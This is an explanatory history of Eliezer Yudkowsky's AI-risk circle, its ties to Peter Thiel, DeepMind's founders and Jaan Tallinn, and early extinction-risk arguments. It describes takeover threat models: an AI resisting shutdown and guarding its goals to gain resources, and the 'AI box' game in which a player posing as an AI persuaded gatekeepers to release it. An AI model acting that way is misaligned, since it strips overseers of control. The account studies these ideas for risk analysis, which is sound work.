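# How Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle influenced technology founders, and how early estimates of AI extinction risk compare over time

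## Who made up the early AI-risk community, and what did it argue?

The early AI-risk community was a small network of writers, programmers and donors who argued, from about 2000, that machines smarter than people could end humanity. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer born in 1979 who never went to college. The network had a charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a few email lists, and later two websites about how to reason well. Some of the people it reached later founded or funded DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). People still disagree about how much the network contributed to these companies' founding and funding, and about how to interpret the probabilities of human extinction that its members and readers gave.

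### From hurry to alarm

The early AI-risk community grew out of the Extropian mailing list, a 1990s email discussion group for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life, including ageing and death. Its contributors included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was later at Oxford, and the teenage Yudkowsky. At the time, Yudkowsky had no fear of intelligent machines and wanted them as soon as possible.

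The fullest account of Yudkowsky's early views is a series of essays he published in 2008, after he had changed his mind. In one of them, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admits that he is unsure of the order of events, or even the years, but the outline is clear enough. In 1996 he came across the idea that a machine smarter than people could design still smarter machines, and he immediately decided to spend his life bringing this about. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field) would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. As he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, so he thought a greater intelligence would surely have better ethics.

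By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument to back this up, which he reconstructs with some pain in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or none is. If *p* is the probability that some are better, the expected value of building a superintelligence is *p* times its value in a world where things matter, plus (1 − *p*) times its value in a world where nothing does. The second value is zero, so he reasoned that one may as well assume life has a meaning, whatever *p* is. Since people have never agreed on what that meaning is, he concluded that they should build a machine intelligent enough to find out. He thought anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that this would be the right thing to do, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong. The older Yudkowsky sees many flaws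 in this argument. The worst is the assumption that "right" names something any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and then feel bound to obey.

In practice, the argument meant moving quickly. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky planned to get any superintelligence by any method that looked as if it might work, preferably by trying all of them at once. On 1 January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropian mailing list and two others. "Singularity" was the group's word for the upheaval that smarter-than-human minds would bring. He founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins provided the initial funding.

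That money helped change the plan. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky describes a thought he had in 2000: even if life turned out to be meaningless, some people might still prefer that an AI not kill them. Brian Atkins, who was funding the work, was probably one of them. This seemed a small gap in the theory, but to close it Yudkowsky had to work out how to write a morality into a machine that did not find one for itself. The more he worked on this, the harder it looked.

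By 2001, Yudkowsky had a name for his goal, Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals are safe for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his long technical document from that June, eleven months after the Institute's founding, asks whether an artificial mind would help people or harm them. Yet he still treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan. He admitted a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, but he still meant the Institute to start writing code as soon as it could afford to. In July 2001, it launched a programming language, Flare, for that purpose.

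*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates Yudkowsky's full reversal to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 design and saw that it would have killed everyone. He concluded that he was not ready to build anything and had to say so, which lost him standing among people who respected working code. One reader who had followed him at the time replied that most of the change had come about a year earlier. Both accounts can be true, since he began to worry within a year of the Institute's founding but took about two years to decide to stop. The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

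The Institute still aimed to build AI. Its stated purpose in tax filings for 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2007 to develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" one. (US charities file these forms after the year ends, so the word "Friendly" in the entry for 2000 may have been written after the change of mind.) The stated purpose did not expressly include raising humanity's chance of surviving new technology until 2010. In 2007 the Institute made Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a generally intelligent machine, its director of research. By then it had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, begun its yearly Singularity Summit and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor. In 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

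Some people who shared the worry thought that stopping to solve safety first was a mistake. One was the AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years after commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He objected that a team with no concrete design for an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do practically any mental task a person can) would miss important problems. He also thought safety would take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that safety couldn't be added as a separate part, because a machine's goals shape its whole design. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in building AGI first if the result was a disaster. Neither reply dealt with Legg's worry that someone less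 careful would build it anyway.

### The argument in four steps

The case that Yudkowsky and his colleagues came to make rests on four claims.

1. *Intelligence gives power.* People dominate other animals because of what their brains can do, and most human tools and institutions are products of those brains. Nor is the human brain likely to be the upper limit. Interviewed by Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky pointed out that nerve fibres carry signals at around a millionth of the speed of light, and saw no reason to think that evolution had done better with the brain's software than with its hardware.

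2. *A machine that can improve itself may improve fast.* The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's version for Horgan uses a single number. Suppose an improvement of size δ makes the machine clever enough to find a further improvement of size *k*δ. One push then yields δ(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) in total. If *k* is 0.5, the sum never exceeds 2δ and the process fizzles. If *k* is 1.5 and stays there, the tenth follow-up is about 58 times as large as the original push. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for people to react, and it needs something more than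 a *k* above 1: each round must also be short.

3. *High intelligence does not bring humane goals.* This is the claim that Yudkowsky had denied until the early 2000s. He came to picture a mind as a process with two parts, a model that predicts what each action would lead to and a function that scores the results. A better model makes the machine better at getting high scores. It does nothing to change what earns them. The community's stock example is a machine that scores the future by the number of paperclips in it. Such a machine could understand human ethics perfectly well and go on making paperclips.

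4. *Almost any goal gives a reason to gain resources and to resist being stopped.* The paperclip machine needs metal, energy and factories, and human bodies and cities consist of atoms it could use. If people switch it off, there will be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent them. It has the same reason to guard its goal. Yudkowsky's illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people: Gandhi, who does not want people dead, refuses to take it. No hatred of humans comes into this at any point. His own 1997 design, he decided, would have turned everything within reach into all-purpose tools, computers with no programs to run among them, and destroyed humanity along the way.

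The conclusion depends on all four claims, but some are more doubtful than others. Few people dispute that intelligence brings power of some kind. The speed of self-improvement is much less certain, because nobody had measured *k*. Yudkowsky argued for a high value from indirect evidence, noting that chess programs had not stalled on reaching human level and that the step from ape to human had not required an enormously larger brain. These facts are evidence against a ceiling just above the human level, but little evidence about whether a machine would take a week or thirty years to get far beyond it.

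Some people inside the community also disputed the idea that a mind works by scoring possible futures. In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko objected that plenty of minds do not work that way, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves tend to end up doing so. Yudkowsky agreed that human minds do not. But the paperclip machine does work that way, and the fourth claim is much weaker for a machine that pursues its goals as loosely as people do.

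The community used a game to explore whether a machine could talk its way out of confinement. One player was an AI sealed in a computer and able only to type, and the other was the gatekeeper who could release it. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002 and once in 2005, and all three gatekeepers let him out. He kept the conversations secret, so others could not judge how he persuaded the gatekeepers. Three games between people are also weak evidence about machines.

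Yudkowsky did say what would prove him wrong. He told Horgan, who had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, that the Institute's work would have been unnecessary in any of three conceivable worlds: one with no intelligence explosion, one in which methods for controlling weak AIs also work on strong ones, and one in which every sufficiently advanced mind turns out to be kind.

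### Hanson's objection

The best-known early challenge came from Robin Hanson, a friend of the community who teaches economics at George Mason University. He and Yudkowsky debated through November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. The posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), open with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can suddenly take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take for an investor to believe this.

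Hanson then offered the closest real case he knew. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He was right about a lot, and in 1968 his team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. If that holds for AI, progress will spread over many companies and countries, and no single machine will leap ahead of the rest.

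Hanson also argued that the gap between a winner and its rivals grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins make the next win easier, and shrinks when information leaks and competitors share standards. Early life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival form, whereas farming and industry let many groups prosper. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking much more easily by then, and he expected that trend to continue.

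Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He argued that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better mouse helped Engelbart's engineers a little, but their brains did most of the inventing and stayed the same. An AI that rewrites its own program improves the part that does the inventing. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant, and did not see why AIs should build on past success any more than human teams do.

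Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle their disagreement by looking at history, since by Hanson's own count no more than three bursts of mutual improvement had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy. Whether someone expects Hanson's future or Yudkowsky's depends on whether they think an AI laboratory resembles Engelbart's laboratory or the arrival of the human brain. They debated again in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which quotes another researcher's complaint that there was a "notable lack of models" of how an explosion could happen. Some economists thought Hanson had conceded too much. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

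This disagreement mattered a lot to anyone thinking of starting a laboratory. If one machine leaps ahead of everything else, the goals its makers gave it determine the future, so it matters greatly who builds it. On Hanson's view, no single team has that much influence.

### Essays on reasoning, and the habit of giving odds

Yudkowsky had meanwhile decided that the argument was failing because of its listeners. According to Timelines, he told a mailing list in April 2003 that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on how to reason. He later explained that he had tried for years to recruit people without success, and had to go back and teach the basics first. One example was that people feel much the same about a disaster whether it kills thousands or millions.

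The book began as blog posts. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote extensively for it about probability, bias and the nature of minds. In February 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong, a site where readers could also post. The people who gathered around the two sites became the rationalist community. The essays were a sincere effort to teach reasoning, but they also attracted supporters. In 2009 the Institute described LessWrong as a "key venue" for recruitment, and some readers became donors. A newcomer who went there to learn how to think might therefore get both the argument about AI and the standards for judging it from the same author.

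Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief based on evidence, was central to the teaching. A person multiplies their starting odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Someone who gives a claim odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) and then sees evidence three times likelier if the claim is true should move to 3 to 9, or 25%. The rule works as well for a machine takeover as for a coin toss, so people in the community got used to giving percentages for events that had never happened and asking others for theirs.

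A number is easier to argue with than "quite likely", and it lets others check later whether its author has changed his mind. But a calculated probability is only as reliable as the odds used to calculate it, and for an event without precedent those odds are a matter of judgement. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a departing member complained that people on the site calculated probabilities before asking how uncertain the calculation was. If it is very uncertain, the member wrote, the data support no conclusion. Yudkowsky told Horgan that the best forecasters often know Bayes's theorem but seldom make up specific probabilities. He valued the theorem more for showing when evidence is too weak to support a claim, which one can often see without figures.

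Two people can also give different percentages because they have different events in mind. Extinction means the death of all humans, as when the paperclip machine uses up everything people need to live. Existential catastrophe is broader and includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If a superintelligence kept a few thousand people alive in a reserve forever, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Some estimates are also conditional, meaning that they apply only if something else happens first. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% if AGI is built this century, thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be, and sees no danger from AI otherwise. Their overall estimate for the century is then 10%. People later came to call all such figures P(doom), an informal name that doesn't show which event is meant or whether the estimate is conditional.

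## How did Peter Thiel come to fund both Yudkowsky and DeepMind?

Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In 2006 he began giving money to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In 2010 he and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became the first major backers of DeepMind, whose founders he had met through Yudkowsky. He has since turned against him, and in 2025 he cited Yudkowsky as an example of what a modern Antichrist would be like.

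### Shane Legg's route to superintelligence

The chain of meetings began in New York at Intelligenesis, a company run by Ben Goertzel, whom the Institute later made its director of research. The company was trying to build WebMind, a program that would think as flexibly as a person. In *Artificial IQ*, Sherwood (2000) compared the work to raising a child, because the staff tried to give the program the means to think without telling it what to think. One of Goertzel's employees was Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had trained in mathematics and become a software engineer. Yudkowsky gave a talk at the company in 2000, and Legg says that talk was when he began to take superintelligence seriously.

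In 2000 Yudkowsky still wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible and had only begun to see a problem with it. His talk may therefore have done more to persuade Legg that such a machine was possible than that it was dangerous. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also influenced Legg, who told TIME that he came to his forecast of an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer.

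Legg took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university. In 2002 he had come up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which he and Goertzel made popular (a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used it five years earlier). In 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent, AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI drops the programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. No real computer could run it, because there are infinitely many programs. But it fits Yudkowsky's picture of a mind as a model and a score, and the definition doesn't require the score to be humane.

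Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so by 2008 he was known among the people who ran and followed the Institute. He had also argued with Yudkowsky that year over whether to solve safety before building AGI.

### What Thiel paid for

Thiel met Yudkowsky in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. Keach Hagey describes their relationship in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In February 2006 Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and in May 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. He also joined its advisory board. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts the foundation's gifts to the Singularity Institute at more than $1,627,000 by about 2018.

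This was a lot of money for the Institute but a modest part of Thiel's giving. In September 2006 he announced $3.5 million for anti-ageing research, and in April 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the new Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found self-governing settlements at sea. AI was one of several speculative causes he funded, and he did not treat it as the most important. Later donors gave the Institute much more. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, as the largest recent supporter, at $15.9 million. Thiel gave when hardly anyone else of his standing took the subject seriously, and his reputation probably helped the Institute as much as his money did.

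Thiel also helped create the Singularity Summit, with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. The first took place at Stanford University in May 2006, and the Institute held one every year until 2012, when it sold the conference to Singularity University, a company Kurzweil had helped found. According to Forbes (2009), more than 800 people attended the fourth summit, in New York in October 2009, and a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and Thiel.

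At that Summit, the moderator of a panel with Thiel and Yudkowsky asked when each had realised that he wanted to change the world. Their answers, reported in The New Atlantis, made them sound like allies, although Thiel was talking about an opportunity and Yudkowsky about a danger. Thiel said he had known from an early age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he learned of the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world".

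Thiel's later memories suggest he had missed the difference. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, transcribes part of a talk he gave at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. Thiel recalled that around 2003 people thought a machine as smart as a person would be somewhat dangerous and hard to make friendly, but were still hopeful overall. He remembered the Institute as pushing an "accelerationist utopian" view of technology, with a little caution.

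That describes the Yudkowsky of 2000 better than the one Thiel met. By 2005 Yudkowsky was no longer in a hurry. But the optimism Thiel saw was partly real. The Institute's stated purpose was still to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky still expected such a machine to be wonderful if someone got its goals right. A donor who cared mainly about faster progress could read this as a plan to build something.

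### The Summit of 2010

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had been the second-best under-14 chess player in the world and had written a best-selling computer game as a teenager. He had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17, long before he could have heard of Yudkowsky.

Hassabis's worry about what such a machine might do seems to have come later, through Legg. In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind based on long interviews with Hassabis, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby traces it to a lecture Legg gave in 2009. This may have been the free public talk at Birkbeck College in London that The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence* advertised for 31 October that year. The UK Transhumanist Association organised the talk, and Legg's outline began with definitions of intelligence,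 moved on to AIXI and ended with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. If Mallaby is right, Yudkowsky influenced Hassabis indirectly, through Legg, who had also read Kurzweil, studied under Hutter and argued with Yudkowsky in public. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never one of the Singularity crowd. But Hassabis did share one of their assumptions, that AI would be safest if a single project built it, and he imagined a group of elite scientists working on it in seclusion.

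The two decided to start a company with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Britain was a poor place to raise money for it. Hassabis had tried to raise money in London for an earlier business, a games studio called Elixir. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that a London financier gave Hassabis a lot to drink over lunch and then offered him a job as a currency trader. AI was also very unfashionable in 2010, and no program could yet reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

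So Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August, where both spoke. According to *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's book, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. They met Thiel at a party at his house in the city. In *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis said he had been preparing for the meeting for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and there was a chessboard in the living room.

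According to Mallaby, Hassabis first talked to Thiel about chess instead of his company. He said the secret of the game is the balance between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. Thiel, a strong player himself, found this interesting and invited him back the next day, when Hassabis pitched his company.

Accounts of the meeting differ a little. When Mallaby told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations, he left Yudkowsky out and said Hassabis met Thiel at the conference itself. Metz and colleagues make Yudkowsky's introduction central. So does DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, which concludes that Google owes him some of its success in AI. The accounts are compatible if the party was part of the Summit weekend, but they leave some doubt about how much the introduction mattered. Hassabis had spent a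 year planning what to say to Thiel and might have reached him some other way. But the two were in the same city for a conference that Yudkowsky's Institute ran and Thiel had helped to start.

### Half a company for two million dollars

Thiel and Founders Fund agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Mallaby rounds this to $2 million at a valuation of $4 million, which gave them half the company, and calls the sum derisory for so large a share. Hassabis accepted because nobody else would fund an AI company whose first product was probably more than a decade away. By the autumn of 2010, he, Legg and Suleyman were at work.

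DeepMind's founders wanted funding that didn't require them to make a product. Thiel understood this. He told Mallaby that founders of a certain kind have one company in them, and that Hassabis's purpose was to build AGI. Hassabis would happily have done it at a university if that had been possible. The founders also thought that their understanding of the risks made them the right people to take them. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in this, since the aim was to reduce the technology's harms, not to stop it. Legg had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky in 2008, that a careful team had to be building AGI to have any say in the outcome.

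Thiel liked ideas that others rejected, and in 2010 AGI was one of them. There is little sign that he invested to make AI safer, and he was not the keenest investor at his own firm. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, Mallaby gave most of the credit to Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner who argued for investing in DeepMind. Nosek had pressed the firm to put more and more money into Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was looking for the next Musk. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. When Hassabis insisted on staying in London, which the other partners considered far too remote, Nosek offered to fly over for the board meetings.

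Yudkowsky's motive is the hardest to explain. His introduction helped to start DeepMind, the first well-funded company devoted to building AGI, even though he thought it was dangerous to build AGI before the safety problem was solved. No one has reported that he gained a stake in the company. He may have preferred builders who at least understood the danger to builders who did not, or he may simply have introduced two people he knew to the host of a party.

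As the sums grew, other partners at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, asked Hassabis what DeepMind's product would be. The question exasperated him because he believed AGI would change every product. Mallaby writes that by late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing further because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund still put some money into the third round, but declined at the last minute to lead it.

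In 2012 most people had never thought about AI, but investors had begun to. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published a program that recognised everyday objects in photographs with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. The three then auctioned their services to technology companies. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, although the three had no product. By the end of the year Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind as well. Someone who looked for neglected ideas therefore had some reason to consider AI "too mainstream".

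Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million. By then Hassabis had recruited Musk as an investor, after meeting him at a conference organised by Thiel's fund. The founders asked any buyer to agree not to use their technology for military purposes and to let an independent board oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Turning down the higher offer is better evidence that the founders were really concerned about safety than anything they said while raising money, though safety was not their only reason. Hassabis needed Google's computers, and by Mallaby's account he had also decided that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg was no more excited by AI than by 3-D printing.

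### Thiel turns against Yudkowsky

Thiel took part in another Singularity Summit in 2011. He told the Oxford Union that when he got back in touch with the people around the Institute in 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast. He said the project had turned into something like an "escapist Burning Man camp", referring to the yearly festival in the Nevada desert, and had gone "from transhumanist to Luddite". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, and Luddites are hostile to new technology.

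A post that Yudkowsky published in April 2022, announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy, settled the matter for Thiel. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human values, or even try very hard, and that it should aim to die with a little more dignity. Some readers thought it was an April Fools' joke because of its date, but Thiel believed Yudkowsky meant it and read it aloud to the students in Oxford. In Hagey's book, Thiel describes Yudkowsky as having become "extremely black-pilled and Luddite" ("black-pilled" is internet slang for being convinced that things are hopeless).

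Thiel was right that Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic, but less accurate about when this began. About three years before the two men met, Yudkowsky had already decided that a carelessly built superintelligence would kill everyone. He later became less hopeful that anyone would build one carefully. In 2006 he was asking for money to solve the problem, and by 2022 he thought there was no time left to solve it. Thiel had been able to support Yudkowsky's concern as long as it came with a plan to build something.

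Hagey reports that in 2023 Thiel warned Altman, whom he had known for years, about how strongly Yudkowsky's ideas influenced OpenAI's staff. That November, members of OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman because, according to Metz and colleagues, they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors and most of the staff sided with Altman, and the attempt failed within five days. Thiel had been right that some people at the company put their fears about AI above loyalty to its chief executive. But the episode is poor evidence that Yudkowsky controlled the workforce, because most employees wanted Altman back.

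Thiel's criticism became public and took a religious form in September 2025, when he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition deceives the world before its end. Recordings leaked the following month. Thiel argued that people in earlier centuries might have pictured the Antichrist as a mad scientist. In the opening lecture on 15 September, quoted by SpaceDaily, he said the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like "Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Fortune (2026) reports that he has also called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

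Thiel's reasoning is roughly that constant talk about the end of the world frightens people into wanting protection. Only a government with power over every country could stop a technology everywhere, so he thinks frightened people will accept one. He expects such a government to promise peace and safety but bring stagnation and tyranny, and he believes it has already begun to form, citing tax treaties and financial surveillance. He also thinks AI is the one technology with a good chance of ending a long period of slow progress, so he sees a movement to halt AI as close to a movement to halt progress altogether.

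Part of this does apply to Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence, with controls on AI chips like those on nuclear weapons. He has also said that governments should be prepared to bomb data centres that violate it. Enforcing this treaty would require more power over states than most international bodies have, and it is fair to ask who would hold that power. The charge that he wants to stop all science is false. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that AI could be a great tutor and useful for finding drugs, but that these benefits were not worth "exterminating all life on Earth". Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* quotes his reply to the lectures, in which he said that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not think linking the Antichrist with proposals to regulate AI companies was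 compatible with conventional Christian belief.

In March 2026, Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome, near the Vatican, where church institutions objected. By July, as Fortune (2026) reported, he had co-written a second, more pointed essay on the Antichrist for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal.

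## How did Yudkowsky's writing change the minds of Jaan Tallinn and other founders?

Peter Thiel met Yudkowsky at a dinner and funded him for years, apparently without sharing his fear of AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet-calling service Skype, spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky's essays before the two first spoke. Tallinn later funded research on AI risk, co-founded two institutes and invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. He has described his change of mind many times, so it is easier to check than most.

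### A year of reading

Tallinn had a background in physics, and before Skype he had run a games company and worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa. eBay bought Skype in 2005, and by 2007 he was looking for something else to do. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he then came across Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity". Its opening lists beginnings, from the first self-copying molecule to the invention of the computer, and ends with the prediction "In less than thirty years, it will end." The magazine took "it" to mean human civilisation.

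Yudkowsky meant the essay as an invitation rather than a warning. He announced it by email in November 1996, when he was 17. In the announcement, *Sites* (1996), he promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he wrote that he decided to devote his life to the subject because of a sentence he read in a library copy of *True Names*, by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The sentence predicted that the world would pass beyond human understanding.

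The essay also argued that computing speed doubles every two years of work, so if AIs do the work, it doubles every two years as they experience them. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quoted the start of this argument. If the AIs begin at human speed, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so in theory the number of doublings in that time has no limit. This holds only if thinking is the only part of research that takes time. A chip factory doesn't run faster because its designers think faster, and physics must stop the process somewhere. Still, ten doublings would make the machines about a thousand times as fast as people.

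Tallinn himself gives more credit to what Yudkowsky wrote later. In April 2026 he said on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he had found Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype, and had read them on Overcoming Bias. The posts were hard to follow because Yudkowsky's were mixed in with Hanson's, had long comment threads and were full of cryptic links. So Tallinn wrote a program that collected everything by Yudkowsky in date order, marked whether each link was worth clicking, and cut off each comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply.

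The two accounts are consistent if the essay led Tallinn to the blog. It matters which one persuaded him because, between writing the two, Yudkowsky had gone from wanting to hurry AI development to being alarmed by it. Someone reading the blog in order would have found his explanation of the change in the posts from autumn 2008.

Tallinn's program had a drawback that he doesn't mention. It collected only Yudkowsky's posts, so it would have left out Hanson's side of their debate, and Hanson was Yudkowsky's best critic at the time. Cutting off the comments would also have hidden any objection made after Yudkowsky stopped answering. Tallinn did read or hear Hanson at some point, since he quoted one of Hanson's jokes in 2021, but he seems to have spent that first year mainly reading Yudkowsky's side, in the order that made it easiest to follow.

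Tallinn never caught up with Yudkowsky's writing. "This man can write faster than I can read," he remembers thinking, so he sent him an email. He introduced himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype" and agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met in 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky told Popular Science that Tallinn had really understood the ideas in detail, which was very rare. After the meeting, Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000, well under half of what Thiel's foundation had given.

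Tallinn's email is better evidence of what changed his mind than anything he has said since. People simplify their memories of how they came to believe something, but he wrote the email at the time, before he had met Yudkowsky. It shows that the essays had already persuaded him of the main point.

### The step that convinced him

In 2018 Tallinn told an audience in San Francisco that his main realisation had been about recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. He had come across the idea in Yudkowsky's posts, which he thought explained it very clearly. He still regarded it as one way things could go badly wrong. He imagined an accident in a laboratory where a system being trained to learn how to learn suddenly began doing so on its own, and nobody could turn it off.

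He also said that he judges an argument by looking for a bug in it, as he would in a program, and if he can't find one he gives the conclusion some probability. He said programmers know what it is like to have a thought fully spelled out, and also to be sure of a program and watch it fail. This method suits an argument made of explicit steps, as Yudkowsky's was, but it is worse at catching a false premise, such as a wrong assumption about how fast AI research can go.

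Tallinn's work may have made the idea seem less strange to him than it did to others. He had seen Kazaa grow explosively, and a few days after Skype's launch he plotted its growth on a logarithmic chart to see how many months it would take to run out of people on Earth. On Manifold in 2026, he compared self-improvement to a virus, because more viruses cause more infections, which make more viruses. He said AI already writes some of the code used to train the next AI and helps design the next chips. This is a milder claim than the one in the 1996 essay, whose machines would pass every limit within four years, while a virus that doubles every two years would only quadruple in that time.

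Over time Tallinn's concern came to depend less on a sudden leap in machine intelligence. By 2018 he thought that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, might produce machines as clever as people that couldn't understand their own workings. Such machines could not quickly redesign themselves, but humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet. In a July 2019 interview with Palladium, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, he warned that researchers might "pull an evolution". Evolution produced human intelligence by running a simple process for a very long time, without understanding anything, and a laboratory with enough computing power might do the same. He suggested that humanity's remaining time might be better measured in computer clock cycles than in years.

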